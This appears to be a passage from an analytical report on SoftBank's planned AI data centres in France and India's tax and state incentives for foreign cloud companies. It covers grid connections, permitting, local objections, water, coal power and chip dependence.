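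France can't build new reactors in time for SoftBank's data centres. EDF started building Flamanville 3 in 2007 and took 17 years to connect it to the grid, and the next reactors it plans aren't due before 2038. SoftBank would mostly use electricity that France now exports, plus some that EDF doesn't produce because it turns reactors down when demand and prices are low.

The surplus is also smaller on cold winter evenings, when France needs it most. Net exports of 90 TWh a year average about 10 GW, but many French homes have electric heating, so each one-degree drop in temperature adds more than 2 GW to evening demand in winter. A data centre that runs day and night adds its full load to that peak. An extra 3 GW is manageable on most days but could be a problem on a few very cold ones.

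Other users want the same surplus. If developers built all of the roughly 10 GW in Chang's total, those data centres alone would absorb nearly all of France's net exports, before any growth in demand from electric cars, heat pumps or electric steelmaking. France can therefore probably supply SoftBank, but it can't promise the same electricity to every announced project.

### Why developers wait for a connection

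A developer who wants to connect directly to the high-voltage grid applies to RTE, which studies what the nearest lines and substations can carry and then offers a route, a price and a date. The developer reserves that capacity by accepting the offer and paying a deposit. The next applicant in the area gets what is left. If too little is left, RTE has to build a new line or substation, which needs its own consultation and permits.

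Connecting a data centre to the grid now often takes longer than building it. Amazon has said that a connection can take up to seven years, particularly in Europe, while construction takes about two (Sia Partners, *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique*, 2026). In the most crowded parts of the Paris region, the wait is up to nine years (Loupia, *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France*, 2026). The region's planning agency, the Institut Paris Region, expects the power capacity of data centres there to rise almost sixfold by 2035, according to the news digest *Centres de données* (Yaktu, 2026).

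RTE's queue includes some projects that nobody will build. Sia Partners found that some operators reserve more grid capacity than they need, to allow for future growth, and the Institut Paris Region has warned about "ghost projects" in the queue. Suppose a substation can supply another 1,000 MW. A developer with one possible customer reserves 600 MW there and at each of two other substations, intending to build at only one. A second developer, who has the money to build and needs 500 MW, must then wait for a new line, although the existing one may never carry its full load. The queue now shows 2,300 MW of demand, but the two developers need only 1,100 MW. This may also partly explain why Business France gives both 6 GW and 15 GW for the power that data-centre developers have secured.

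### Prepared sites

The state is trying to solve this by choosing sites before finding developers. According to *Rencontres des centres de données* (2026), a ministry document, it had identified 63 sites as suitable for data centres by January 2026, based on land, grid capacity and local acceptance, and developers had secured 26 of them. Five of these sites could get more than 700 MW within three to four years. They include Bosquel, the port of Dunkirk, Data4's site at Escaudain and the MGX campus at Fouju. Bouchain's 400 MW data centre does not need a connection that large.

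The document calls these five sites "fast track", which is easily confused with fast-track status. The status concerns planning permission, while RTE's "Fast Track" procedure concerns the grid connection, and a project can have one without the other.

Three to four years is much shorter than nine, but still slow for SoftBank's timetable. MGX signed the first agreement under the accelerated connection procedure in January 2026, so SoftBank can't have signed one for Bosquel any earlier. If the three to four years run from signing, Bosquel would get its full power in 2029 at the earliest. That would fit Macron's timetable but not the 2028 opening that La Tribune Dimanche reported, unless SoftBank opens part of the campus on a smaller temporary connection.

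Dunkirk has plenty of power nearby but not enough lines and substations. The Gravelines nuclear plant, just along the coast from Loon-Plage, has six reactors with a total capacity of about 5.4 GW. RTE plans to spend €1.5 billion reinforcing the local grid and treats the area as a top priority, according to ÉcosystèmeD (2025), a Dunkirk organisation that supports the plan. But RTE drew up the plan for factories switching from fossil fuels to electricity and for the new battery industry, so a data centre of more than 1 GW would compete with them for the capacity.

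The new lines also show how long such work takes, even in a priority area:

| Date | Step for the new Dunkirk substation and lines |
|---|---|
| March to April 2023 | RTE consults the public on a 400,000-volt substation and two overhead lines |
| May 2025 | RTE asks ministers for an exemption from the law protecting the coast |
| July 2025 | The environmental authority gives its opinion |
| October to November 2025 | A public inquiry takes place |
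| February 2026 | Ministers grant the exemption |

The first date comes from RTE (2023) and the others from the Ministère de la ville et du logement's *Arrêté du 8 février 2026* (2026). RTE had spent almost three years on the project by the time of the order, under which the project still needs any other permits that apply. SoftBank's 2031 date for Dunkirk gives RTE about five years to finish, which is feasible but leaves little time for delays from a lawsuit.

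The port is a state body under two ministries, according to its call for companies interested in a large industrial site (Grand Port Maritime de Dunkerque, 2026). RTE (2026) studied whether a very large electricity user could have an accelerated connection at the port's site in Bourbourg, next to Loon-Plage, but described the resulting note as a non-binding working document. This may be the land SoftBank wants, but neither the port nor SoftBank has said so.

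### What fast-track status changes

The green-industry law of 23 October 2023 created fast-track status ("projet d'intérêt national majeur") to speed up large industrial and infrastructure projects, according to Batiactu's *Vers un changement d'échelle pour les data centers ?* (2026). A law of 26 May 2026 on simplifying economic life opened the status to data centres, four days before SoftBank announced its plan.

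The government grants the status by decree, project by project. A version of the bill at the Assemblée nationale required a data centre to be particularly important for the digital transition, the ecological transition or national sovereignty. Under that version, the government could consider investment, installed power and support for a competitive domestic industry. Almost any gigawatt-scale project could meet such broad criteria, so the government has wide discretion.

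The most useful account of the final law is *Centres de données (data centers)* by Gossement (2026), an environmental lawyer. Under this law, the prefect, who represents the state in each département, takes over the building-permit application from the local authority. The state can also change local zoning plans to fit the project, which matters where the land is still farmland. A mayor or local council can therefore no longer hold up the project by refusing to rezone the land. EGE's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a report from a Paris business school, criticises the status for this reason and recommends giving local officials some of their powers back.

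But Parliament left out one of the main advantages available to other projects with this status. A developer whose building would harm protected species must show an overriding public interest to get an exemption. For a factory, the government can recognise that interest by decree at the start, which forces opponents to challenge it early. It can't do this for a data centre, so a court could still overturn the exemption after SoftBank has spent several years on a site. Delfineo's *French simplification law* (2026), a summary from April, lists early recognition among the benefits for data centres, but Gossement's reading is safer to rely on because it is based on the law as published.

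The law also added two obstacles. Authorities can refuse a building permit because of "structural tensions" over water, and developers must pay an extra contribution if they want a data centre to draw power from the transmission grid without any limit. The contribution gives developers a reason to accept cuts when demand is high, which would help with the winter peak. Gossement doubts that the law as a whole simplifies much.

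The industry hopes for far more. Delfineo quotes an estimate that large sites take five to seven years to deliver in France, against a target of about ten months with the new status. Nobody builds a gigawatt data centre in ten months, so the target must be for the permits, and the fairer comparison is with the roughly two years Delfineo gives for an ordinary building permit. *Plug Baby Plug* (2026), a report by the Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages, first proposed opening the status to data centres. Its second proposal was a single fast track covering both the project and its grid connection, which also suggests that the status doesn't solve everything.

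### What consultation remains

Fast-tracked projects still need an environmental assessment, and the public still has the right to comment. In a January 2026 parliamentary answer, the government described the remaining steps for Fouju (Assemblée nationale, *Centre de données à Fouju*). The developer submits a study of the effects on wildlife, water and the surrounding area. The environmental authority then publishes an opinion on the study, and a single public inquiry covers both the environmental and planning permits.

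Bosquel has an extra step before these, a public consultation. On 17 August 2026 SoftBank's project company there, Silver Bands France Computcenter Bosquel, and RTE jointly asked the national commission for public debate (Commission nationale du débat public) to appoint someone to oversee it. The commission's *Décision n° 2026 / 77 / LE BOSQUEL AI FACTORY / 1* (2026) named two guarantors, Jean-Michel Stiévenard and Jean Raymond Wattiez, on 2 September. The consultation covers both the data centre and its high-voltage connection. Guarantors check that everyone gets a fair hearing but give no opinion on the project, and the developer decides what to do with the results.

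This consultation, including the guarantors' report and the developer's reply, must end before the developer files its first permit application, according to slides from Cerdd, a sustainable-development centre in Hauts-de-France. French law allows up to three months for the consultation itself, one for the report and two for the reply. SoftBank could take less time than that, but even if it applied for permits in January 2027 and received them within the ten-month target, it could not start building until November. With two years of construction, Bosquel would open at the end of 2029.

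Microsoft's experience in Alsace suggests that ten months is optimistic. Microsoft unveiled a €2 billion data centre there in mid-2024. Two years later, the project had only just received a favourable opinion from its public inquiry, which allowed the prefect to start examining it, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft makes progress with EUR 2 bln data centre project in Alsace*. It has since obtained several of its main permits, but residents and associations have announced a legal challenge, Yaktu reported. Lawsuits were delaying the MGX campus at Fouju by October 2026, according to Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l'avenir* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plaintiffs.

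### Which project got the status in November?

The one-line item on Eastmoney about fast-track status for SoftBank's 1.3 GW project cites no decree, but the government can grant that status only by decree. If the item is right, an official text should identify the commune.

Bosquel is the most likely site. Louis's figure of 1.4 GW is close to 1.3 GW and far from the 1 GW that SoftBank announced in May. Bosquel is also the only one of the three sites with a known project company and a formal consultation under way. It is on farmland, where the power to change local zoning is most useful.

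However, Loon-Plage could be the project that got the status. If Bosquel has grown to 1.4 GW and the first phase is still 3.1 GW, subtracting Bosquel and Bouchain leaves exactly 1.3 GW for Loon-Plage. But SoftBank hadn't clearly won the land there.

### What residents object to

Bosquel is a village of about 350 people, 20 km from Amiens. Some residents have founded an association, Aprob2V, to protect it and the neighbouring villages. Louis writes that they oppose data centres anywhere, not only near their homes. Opponents elsewhere have chosen SoftBank's project as a symbolic target as they try to organise nationally against a well-connected industry lobby, according to La Lettre's *La fronde anti-data centers s'organise en France* (2026). Only eight months earlier, the ministry had listed Bosquel among the sites it considered locally acceptable.

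The strongest objection is to the land the campus would take, 64 hectares of farmland. The association of communes bought a few hectares beside the motorway for a business park about twenty years ago, so most of the site must come from elsewhere. *Pour eux, la vie des gens ne compte pas* (Pocréaux, 2026), an article in the left-wing paper Fakir, describes the land as confiscated and says the project overrides both regulations and citizens.

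**Water** use is harder to judge because Louis says the data centre would take tens of thousands of cubic metres from the local groundwater but doesn't say over what period. If the figure is yearly, it equals the home use of a few hundred to about 1,600 people, which is noticeable in a rural area but small for a project of this size. The objection is much stronger if the figure is monthly.

**Heat and noise** also worry residents. Pocréaux reports a fear that temperatures will rise by several degrees for kilometres around. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. But in a light breeze of 4 metres per second, 1.4 GW of heat spread through a stream of air 2 km wide and 200 metres deep would warm it by only about 0.7°C. The effect would be larger close to the buildings and on still nights, so residents have good reason to ask for a study. The noise would come mainly from cooling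 fans and backup generator tests, and its level depends on a design that SoftBank has not yet published.

The data centres would probably use more electricity than their opponents suggest. Louis equates 1.4 GW with the consumption of a million households, but at the French average of about 5 MWh a year per household, it is closer to 2.5 million. The effect on bills is less clear. France's electricity surplus helps keep its wholesale prices below its neighbours', and large new users would reduce that surplus. But they would also pay grid charges, which would spread the cost of the network over more consumption. One project of about 1 GW is unlikely to change household bills much, but 10 GW of new projects could.

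Jobs are the main benefit on offer, but Louis argues there are too few of them. The developers expect 350 to 450 permanent jobs. Louis says they admit that half won't go to local people because too few are qualified. That leaves about 200 jobs for a département with 26,670 people registered as unemployed and fully available for work.

Officials have defended the project mainly on economic grounds. Rollon Mouchel-Blaisot, the prefect of the Somme, cited permanent jobs and support for research and innovation in the Bosquel announcement republished by StorageNewsletter. Alain Desfosses, who heads the association of communes, said the partners had designed the project in dialogue with local people and that the endowment fund and community spaces reflected this, according to Blackridge Research's *SoftBank Group and Sesterce Launch Joint Venture*. Both men made these statements at the launch in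 May, before the formal consultation, and neither mentioned groundwater, heat or noise. Under fast-track status, Mouchel-Blaisot would also decide on the project's building permit, which makes his public praise for it awkward.

### What the 2027 election could change

France elects a new president in spring 2027, and Macron can't stand for a third consecutive term. Stanciuc (2026) argued in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that Macron has tied his legacy to AI, and to SoftBank's plan in particular. SoftBank will probably still be waiting for its main permits when he leaves office.

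The next president would have considerable influence over the sites. The government decides who gets fast-track status and appoints the prefects who handle the permits. It also owns EDF, the landlord at Bouchain, and oversees the port of Dunkirk. A new government couldn't easily cancel a permit or lease SoftBank already held, but it could delay or refuse the next one. Each agreement SoftBank signs before the election therefore reduces its political risk.

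La France insoumise, the main party of the radical left, has set out the clearest objections to such projects. Its deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin told the government in January that the Fouju campus would use as much power as the Flamanville reactor produces, deepen France's dependence on foreign companies and serve artificial needs. He wanted the state to plan computing capacity according to recognised needs instead. Édouard Geffray, the education minister, replied for the government that hosting data in France brings it under European law and that France, unlike its neighbours, has abundant low-carbon electricity.

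For the other parties, the table infers a likely approach from their long-standing policies on energy and planning.

| Party | Relevant policy | Likely effect on SoftBank's sites |
|---|---|---|
| Macron's centrist allies | New reactors, faster permits | Little change |
| Les Républicains (right) | New reactors, lighter regulation | Little change |
| Rassemblement national (far right) | New reactors, electricity prices set nationally, priority for French interests | Power stays available, but SoftBank might face new terms on price or ownership |
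| Socialists | Keep existing reactors, stronger environmental rules | Slower permits and more conditions |
| Communists | New reactors, public control of energy | Support for the power supply, less for a foreign owner |
| Ecologists | No new reactors, lower energy use | Opposition to sites without permits |
| La France insoumise | End nuclear power, plan digital capacity publicly | Opposition to sites without permits |

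The Rassemblement national is the hardest to predict. It supports nuclear power and industry, which favours SoftBank, but it also wants cheap French electricity to benefit French households and firms first. A government that held this view might question giving so much of it to a Japanese company's tenants, most of them probably American.

### The three sites in December 2026

SoftBank had not begun building at Bosquel by July 2026, contrary to some claims. It only asked for a consultation there in August, and it can't apply for a permit until that ends. It is very unlikely to have started building at the other two sites by July, because it had no final lease at Bouchain and possibly no land at Loon-Plage. Surveys and soil tests may have started, but these don't commit SoftBank to building anything.

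**Bosquel** has made the most progress. It has a project company, an official consultation, a place on the state's list for accelerated connection and probably fast-track status. On 4 December Pocréaux still described the data centre as something that was supposed to come. An opening in 2028 now looks unlikely, but the end of 2029 is possible if the permits and grid connection are on time.

**Loon-Plage** depends on the port's choice of developer and on RTE's new lines. RTE has the coastal exemption for those lines, but SoftBank has announced neither a lease nor a connection agreement. The site accounts for roughly half of the first phase, so a delay there would hurt the 2031 target most.

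**Bouchain** was still at the planning stage when Data Center Map listed it in June, and neither EDF nor SoftBank has since announced a preliminary lease. Unlike the other two sites, it has the advantage of existing power lines and a single state-owned landlord. Bouchain is the smallest of the three sites, but it could open first if local opposition delays Bosquel.

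## What did India offer, and what could hold its data centres back?

France mainly offered developers sites, power and faster permits, while India's central government offered foreign cloud companies a tax exemption until 31 March 2047. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed the exemption in the budget of 1 February 2026, and Parliament loosened its conditions in August. Individual states also help with land and electricity, and India has a very large domestic market. But its grid runs mostly on coal, its two main data-centre cities are short of water, and it imports its AI chips and most of the AI models it uses.

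### Why cloud companies wanted tax relief

Until 2026, a foreign cloud company that served a customer in Singapore from a server in Mumbai risked an Indian tax bill. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, meaning a fixed place through which it does business. Indian authorities have read this term broadly, according to Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala (2026), in *Rewiring digital nexus*, an analysis sponsored by their law firm. In 2007 a Delhi tax tribunal decided that computer terminals in Indian travel agencies gave the booking company Galileo a permanent establishment, because Galileo supplied and controlled them. A 2018 ruling on MasterCard applied similar reasoning to devices that an Indian subsidiary owned. A data centre might well have counted too, and India could then have taxed part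 of the profit from customers with no connection to the country.

Foreign operators asked the tax authorities for help in 2025. In June of that year, Goreja reported for Business Standard that officials planned to clarify the existing rules but were unlikely to offer relief. The government changed its position within eight months.

### Who qualifies

The exemption covers a foreign company's income from "procuring data centre services from a specified data centre" (Finance Bill, reproduced by TaxGuru). The August amendment kept the basic design but removed most of the approvals, according to the government's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, on TaxGuru.

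| | Finance Act 2026 | After the August amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company | The government must name it in an official notice | No notice needed |
| Data centre | Belongs to an approved scheme, and the IT ministry must name it | Neither needed, but the government can set conditions by rule |
| Control of the data centre | An Indian company owns and operates it | An Indian company owns or leases it, and operates it |
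| Infrastructure | The foreign company owns and operates none of it | Unchanged |
| Sales to users in India | Must go through an Indian reseller | Unchanged |
| End date | 31 March 2047 | Unchanged |

An "Indian company" can have a foreign owner. The Income Tax Department confirmed that the tax treatment is the same whether the data centre belongs to an Indian group or a foreign company's subsidiary, according to *Budget 2026 Brings Tax Relief for Foreign Cloud Companies in India* (Verma, 2026). Amazon already has one Indian subsidiary that runs data centres and another that resells AWS to Indian customers, so it would have little to reorganise.

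### How a company would use the exemption

Suppose an American cloud company's Indian subsidiary has a data centre that costs $100 million a year to run, including wear on its servers, and supplies all the capacity to its parent for $115 million. The tax office accepts this price without a detailed check because the markup meets the 15% "safe harbour" on cost described in PIB's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026). India taxes the subsidiary's $15 million profit at about 25% and collects $3.8 million.

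The parent then sells the computing to customers in Asia and Europe for $200 million. If it has no other costs, it makes a profit of $85 million, and India taxes none of it. Without the exemption, officials might have attributed half of that profit to India and charged the 35% rate for foreign companies, a tax of about $15 million. The parent's home country may still tax the profit.

The infrastructure rule is awkward for AI because it bars the parent company from owning any of the data centre's resources. Vasudevan and colleagues warn of complications if the parent owns some of the equipment inside. Amazon would probably have to sell its Trainium chips to its Indian subsidiary or lose the exemption on income from them.

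It is also unclear how far the exemption covers sales to Indian customers. If a customer in Pune pays the Indian reseller $100 and the reseller passes $95 to the American parent, India taxes the reseller's profit on the remaining $5. India Briefing's *Budget 2026 Explainer* treats the parent's income from the $95 as exempt. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* seems to limit the exemption to services for customers abroad. Vasudevan and colleagues think that a company renting out storage or computing can argue for full exemption, but that a streaming service, which only keeps its films on the servers, has a weaker case. A chatbot subscription probably falls between the two.

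The exemption came too late to explain most of the American pledges. Google announced its plan in October 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon announced theirs that December. The companies may have expected some relief, since the industry was already lobbying for it, but only the $13 billion that Amazon added in June 2026 came after the budget.

### What Maharashtra and Telangana add

Indian states compete for data centres. S&P Global ranked Telangana's policy the most attractive in October 2026, with Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh also near the top, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Leads India With Most Attractive Data Centre Policy* (2026). Gujarat offered hyperscalers the most generous measures on electricity and ease of doing business.

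**Telangana**, whose capital is Hyderabad, has had a data-centre policy since 2016. The policy offers help with land, electricity from two separate grid lines and the freedom to buy renewable power directly from producers. In June 2026 the state identified 1,500 acres near Hyderabad for what it called India's first data-centre city, according to *Telangana plans India's first data centre city near Hyderabad* (Khan, 2026).

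**Maharashtra**, whose capital is Mumbai, waives stamp duty on land and duty on electricity for qualifying data centres, and lets them build larger buildings on a plot than the usual rules allow. In August it also waived stamp duty on land transfers within a corporate group for renewable-energy projects (Prokerala, *Maha Cabinet waives stamp duty on intra-group land transfers*, 2026). That could make it cheaper to supply data centres with clean power.

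### The pull of India's own market

Amazon, Microsoft and Google would need Indian data centres even without the tax exemption. India has close to a billion internet users, and OpenAI and Anthropic both count it as their second-largest market. Since 2018 the central bank has required companies to store Indian payment data inside the country. Undersea cables land in Mumbai and Chennai, making them practical bases for serving the rest of Asia, according to a report by the brokerage ICICI Securities summarised in *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026).

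The exemption therefore matters most for exports. A bank in Mumbai needs its data nearby whatever the tax rules are, but Amazon can serve a customer in Jakarta from Mumbai, Singapore or Sydney, and tax can affect which city it chooses.

### How Amazon's plan compares with the other pledges

| Company | Amount | Period | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $48 billion, of which just over $21 billion for AI and cloud | 2026 to 2030 | Not given | Building near Hyderabad begun in July 2026 |
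| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Not given | Announced in December 2025, partly to expand in Hyderabad |
| Google | $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | About 1 GW | Announced in October 2025 for Visakhapatnam, with Adani and Airtel |
| Reliance | $110 billion | Seven years from 2026 | Several GW | Announced in February 2026, with a first 120 MW at Jamnagar due that year |
| Adani | $100 billion | By 2035 | 5 GW | Announced in February 2026 |
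| OpenAI and Tata | Not given | Not given | 100 MW, perhaps rising to 1 GW | Customer agreement announced in February 2026 |

ICICI Securities put the American companies' commitments to AI-focused data centres at $80.5 billion. That equals the sum of the three headline figures, so it must include Amazon's spending on warehouses, deliveries and other businesses. If only the AI and cloud part of Amazon's pledge is counted, the total falls to about $54 billion. Amazon's share is still the largest, about a fifth more than Microsoft's, but Microsoft plans to spend its money over four years instead of five. Amazon would therefore average $4.2 billion a year and Microsoft $4.4 billion.

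The size of **Google's** plan is clearer, but its $15 billion is probably not enough to build and equip all of it. At the cost per gigawatt of SoftBank's Ohio plan or Nebius's French site, that would pay for roughly 300 to 400 MW with chips installed. Google may be relying on its partners to pay for some of the buildings and power, or it may add chips later from another budget. Adani is one of those partners, so some of the construction may also count towards Adani's $100 billion.

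**Reliance**, the conglomerate run by Mukesh Ambani, made the largest pledge, $110 billion, and has the most to do to show it can deliver. It would have to spend nearly $16 billion a year, about what it spent on capital projects across all its businesses, from oil refining to mobile phones, in the year to March 2025. It has land and energy projects at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, but its cloud business is much smaller than Amazon's. It could spend a great deal at Jamnagar and still fall far short of its pledge.

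**OpenAI and Tata** announced no large sum, but OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). SoftBank's French sites have no named customer. The first 100 MW would run about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and the project might grow to 1 GW. In September HyperVault also planned a 1 GW campus on 250 acres in Hyderabad for ₹700 billion, or about $7.4 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Tatas' HyperVault to build India’s Largest 1GW AI Data Centre in Hyderabad* (2026). That is close to what Data4 plans to pay per gigawatt in France for buildings without computers, so someone else would again have to pay for the chips.

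### Can the grid supply them?

India had about 1,280 MW of cloud data-centre capacity in early 2026, according to industry estimates that PIB cited, and expected four to five times as much by 2030, or 5.1 to 6.4 GW. SoftBank's first phase in France alone would be more than twice India's existing total. If the forecast is right, many of the sites pledged in India will open after 2030 or not at all.

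At full load, 6.4 GW of data centres would use about 56 TWh of electricity a year, around 3% of the more than 1,800 TWh India generates. The country can probably supply that, but getting the power to a particular site at all hours is harder. ICICI Securities listed delays in power connections among the main risks. Some solar farms in Rajasthan have had to cut their output at midday because the lines couldn't carry it all, while demand stays high after sunset.

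Coal still produces around 70% of India's electricity. More than half of the country's generating capacity now uses non-fossil sources, but solar panels and wind turbines run for fewer hours than coal plants. Generating an average kilowatt-hour emits about 700 grams of carbon dioxide in India and roughly 20 grams in France. A 1 GW data centre running all year on average grid power would therefore cause about 6 million tonnes of emissions in India and 0.2 million in France.

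Amazon and its rivals buy renewable power to offset their electricity use, usually by matching the yearly totals. If a data centre uses 100 units by day and 100 by night, and its owner buys 200 units of solar power, the totals match, but other power plants still have to supply the data centre at night. Batteries can store some of the solar power for later, at extra cost.

Maharashtra wants to raise the share of renewables in its grid from 17% to 50% by 2030, through a ₹123 billion programme (about $1.3 billion) for clean energy and storage. Its separate plan for 16,000 MW of solar power is meant to run farmers' irrigation pumps during the day, so it will do little to power data centres in Thane at night.

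### Water and land in Mumbai and Hyderabad

ICICI Securities expects Indian data centres' water use to more than double by 2030. A site's water use depends on its cooling. Evaporative cooling saves electricity but uses up water. At a typical rate of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 500 MW site would use about 22 million litres a day, the amount India's planning standard for cities allots to about 160,000 people. That is only about 0.5% of Mumbai's supply, but the city depends on lakes that the monsoon refills and has to ration water when the rains are poor. Hyderabad pipes much of its water from the Krishna and Godavari rivers, more than 100 km away.

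Other systems recirculate the same liquid and cool it with fans. They use far less water but more electricity, and the fans are noisy. Amazon's water permit at Thane covers only drinking water and toilets, which suggests the cooling there will need little fresh water from the city. If so, the residents' complaints about noise and heat are more serious than their complaint about water.

These protests have already affected state policy. Maharashtra's pollution board and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay are drafting rules on where data centres can go and how they must operate, according to Gajara (2026), in *Maharashtra To Soon Have A Data Centre Policy*. The board wants buffer zones between data centres and homes, noise barriers, and treated wastewater for cooling instead of fresh city water. It expected to finish the rules within a few months of September. The zoning rules seem aimed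 at future sites, so they may come too late to move Amazon's.

India has more land for data centres than it can use soon. ICICI Securities counted over 10.5 GW of capacity at the "land-banking" stage, where a developer holds a plot but has not yet built on it. That is eight times the country's existing capacity. At the density of Tata's campus, Telangana's 1,500 acres could hold another 6 GW. However, acquiring land is only an early step, and land is much scarcer in Mumbai, which is partly why Amazon is building close to people's homes there.

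### Dependence on foreign chips and models

India has many chip designers but no factory that can make advanced AI chips. Tata is building a chip factory in Gujarat with the Taiwanese company PSMC, but it will make chips at 28 nanometres and above, for products such as cars and household electronics, using processes several generations behind those used for leading AI chips. For years to come, nearly every AI chip in an Indian data centre will be designed by an American company and made in Taiwan.

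This gives the US government a say in how much compute India can have. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's imports of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before the caps took effect. In February 2026 the two governments agreed to increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. But another administration could revive the caps.

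Indian companies are more exposed to such limits than Amazon is. Under the withdrawn rule, large American cloud companies could have applied for a general authorisation to install chips abroad, while an Indian company buying its own chips would have had to fit under the national cap or seek separate approval. A similar rule could slow Reliance and Tata while Amazon kept building, which would make India even more dependent on American providers.

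Access to models is a separate weakness, as the American export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. An Indian bank could lose access to a model running in Mumbai even if the building, the chips and its data stayed where they were. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, carry less of this risk because nobody can withdraw a copy already on an Indian server.

A foreign provider has already cut off a large company in India. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. India had not imposed such sanctions itself, and keeping the data in the country would not have prevented the suspension, because Microsoft controlled the accounts.

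### The objections, and the government's reply

Only foreign companies can use the exemption. An Indian cloud company that serves a customer in Singapore pays Indian tax of about 25% on its profit, while an American rival renting space in the same data centre pays no Indian tax on the same sale. The government has responded through PIB that the data centre and the reseller are Indian companies and pay tax like any other. That is true, but it doesn't help an Indian company that wants to compete with AWS rather than host or resell its services. Tata and Adani earn rent from their data centres, but the foreign companies renting from them keep most of the untaxed profit.

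India also asks for little in return. The exemption requires no minimum investment, number of jobs or share of capacity for Indian researchers. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, had lobbied to keep it that way and welcomed the August changes. It argued that the exemption should provide tax certainty and not be used to impose unrelated conditions on investment or sourcing, according to Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). The government could have put one or two conditions in the law without requiring approvals, which Nasscom rightly says cause delay. It has now promised the benefit for two decades, though it can still add conditions for data centres by rule.

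Parliament hardly examined these questions. On 6 August, the lower house passed the amendment without debate while opposition members shouted slogans about other issues, according to The New Indian Express' *Amid din, Lok Sabha passes taxation bill to promote domestic electronics manufacturing* (2026). The upper house discussed it but could not block it because it was a money bill. Sitharaman defended the wider package as a way to attract investment, boost manufacturing and create jobs, according to *Parliament Clears Taxation Bill; No UPI MDR for Small Traders* (2026). India might never have collected much of the tax it is giving up, since a company that feared the tax would have served its foreign customers from another country.

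State subsidies are easier to count, and some are large. In October 2025 Priyank Kharge, the IT minister of Karnataka, complained that Andhra Pradesh was giving Google ₹220 billion (about $2.5 billion) in incentives, a sixth of Google's planned investment. Kharge was not a neutral observer, since Karnataka competes with Andhra Pradesh for such projects, but his complaint shows how states can bid against each other until the company keeps much of the benefit. Ziyauallah Khan (2026), in *Modi Govt's Push for Data Centres*, argues more broadly that the industry's expansion has to remain accountable to society and the environment.

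On foreign ownership, the government points to its own computing programme, the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion. It pays private operators to rent GPUs to Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies at a discount. By February 2026 it offered about 38,000 GPUs at around ₹65 (about 70 cents) an hour, and the government had announced 20,000 more. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, used the programme to train models for Indian languages from scratch. The programme gives Indian developers compute that no foreign cloud company can take away, but its chips are also imported and its scale is small. At about 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling, 38,000 GPUs need a little over 50 MW, around a tenth of the capacity that Amazon's AI and cloud budget might buy.

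In the longer term, the government wants more of the hardware to be made in India. The 2026 budget launched a second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, covering chip design, materials and manufacturing equipment, with ₹10 billion (about $106 million) for its first year. Amazon's planned AI and cloud spending in India would exceed that sum in ten days. The budget also raised the allocation for a separate electronics-components scheme from about ₹220 billion to ₹400 billion. The money may help Indian companies supply parts, servers and simpler chips, but it won't give India a source of advanced AI chips before Amazon's plan ends in 2030.

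## Did Macron's and Modi's personal diplomacy win the deals?

In early July 2026 CNBC reported that Macron and Modi were leading personal "charm offensives" to bring AI investment to their countries. Both had stepped up contacts with the heads of the largest technology companies that year, according to Skai's *Από τον Μακρόν έως τον Μόντι* (2026), a Greek summary of the CNBC article.

Other outlets made similar or stronger claims. tportal's *Francuska i Indija žele postati AI supersile* (2026), a Croatian article, credited Macron with personally convincing Son. The Next Web's *Macron and Modi are winning the AI infrastructure race with text messages* went furthest, claiming that Macron won the SoftBank deal by texting Son, that Modi secured $48 billion from Amazon after meeting Jassy, and that personal diplomacy was deciding the contest for AI data centres. It warned that such pledges often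 come to little. But it also reported that construction was under way in France, though SoftBank had not yet applied for a permit at Bosquel.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly good in SoftBank's case and weak in Amazon's.

### From a dinner in Tokyo to 5 GW

Macron visited Japan from 31 March to 2 April, according to the *Déclaration conjointe du Président de la République française* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. During the visit, he had dinner with Son in Tokyo and recommended France for its nuclear power and its faster permits for AI sites, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Il Sole 24 Ore's *SoftBank invests 75 billion in France to build Europe's largest AI hub* (2026).

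At the Élysée on 1 June, Son described his conversation with Macron. Macron suggested that SoftBank use French electricity for an AI data centre, and Son answered that he could build one if France had the power. Macron then asked, "Masa, are you quick?", because he wanted something to announce at Choose France two months later. Son offered to try for 2 GW if the French government helped, and they agreed to have their teams look for sites together. Son later said by text message that he might go for 5 GW.

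| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Fluidstack drops its project at Bosquel, which frees the site |
| 1 or 2 April | Macron and Son have dinner in Tokyo, and Son offers 2 GW |
| April and May | Son raises his offer to 5 GW by text message while the two teams look for sites |
| 24 April | EDF invites developers to apply for the Bouchain site |
| 26 May | A new law opens fast-track status to data centres |
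| 30 May | SoftBank announces its 5 GW plan |
| 1 June | Macron and Son appear together at the Élysée |

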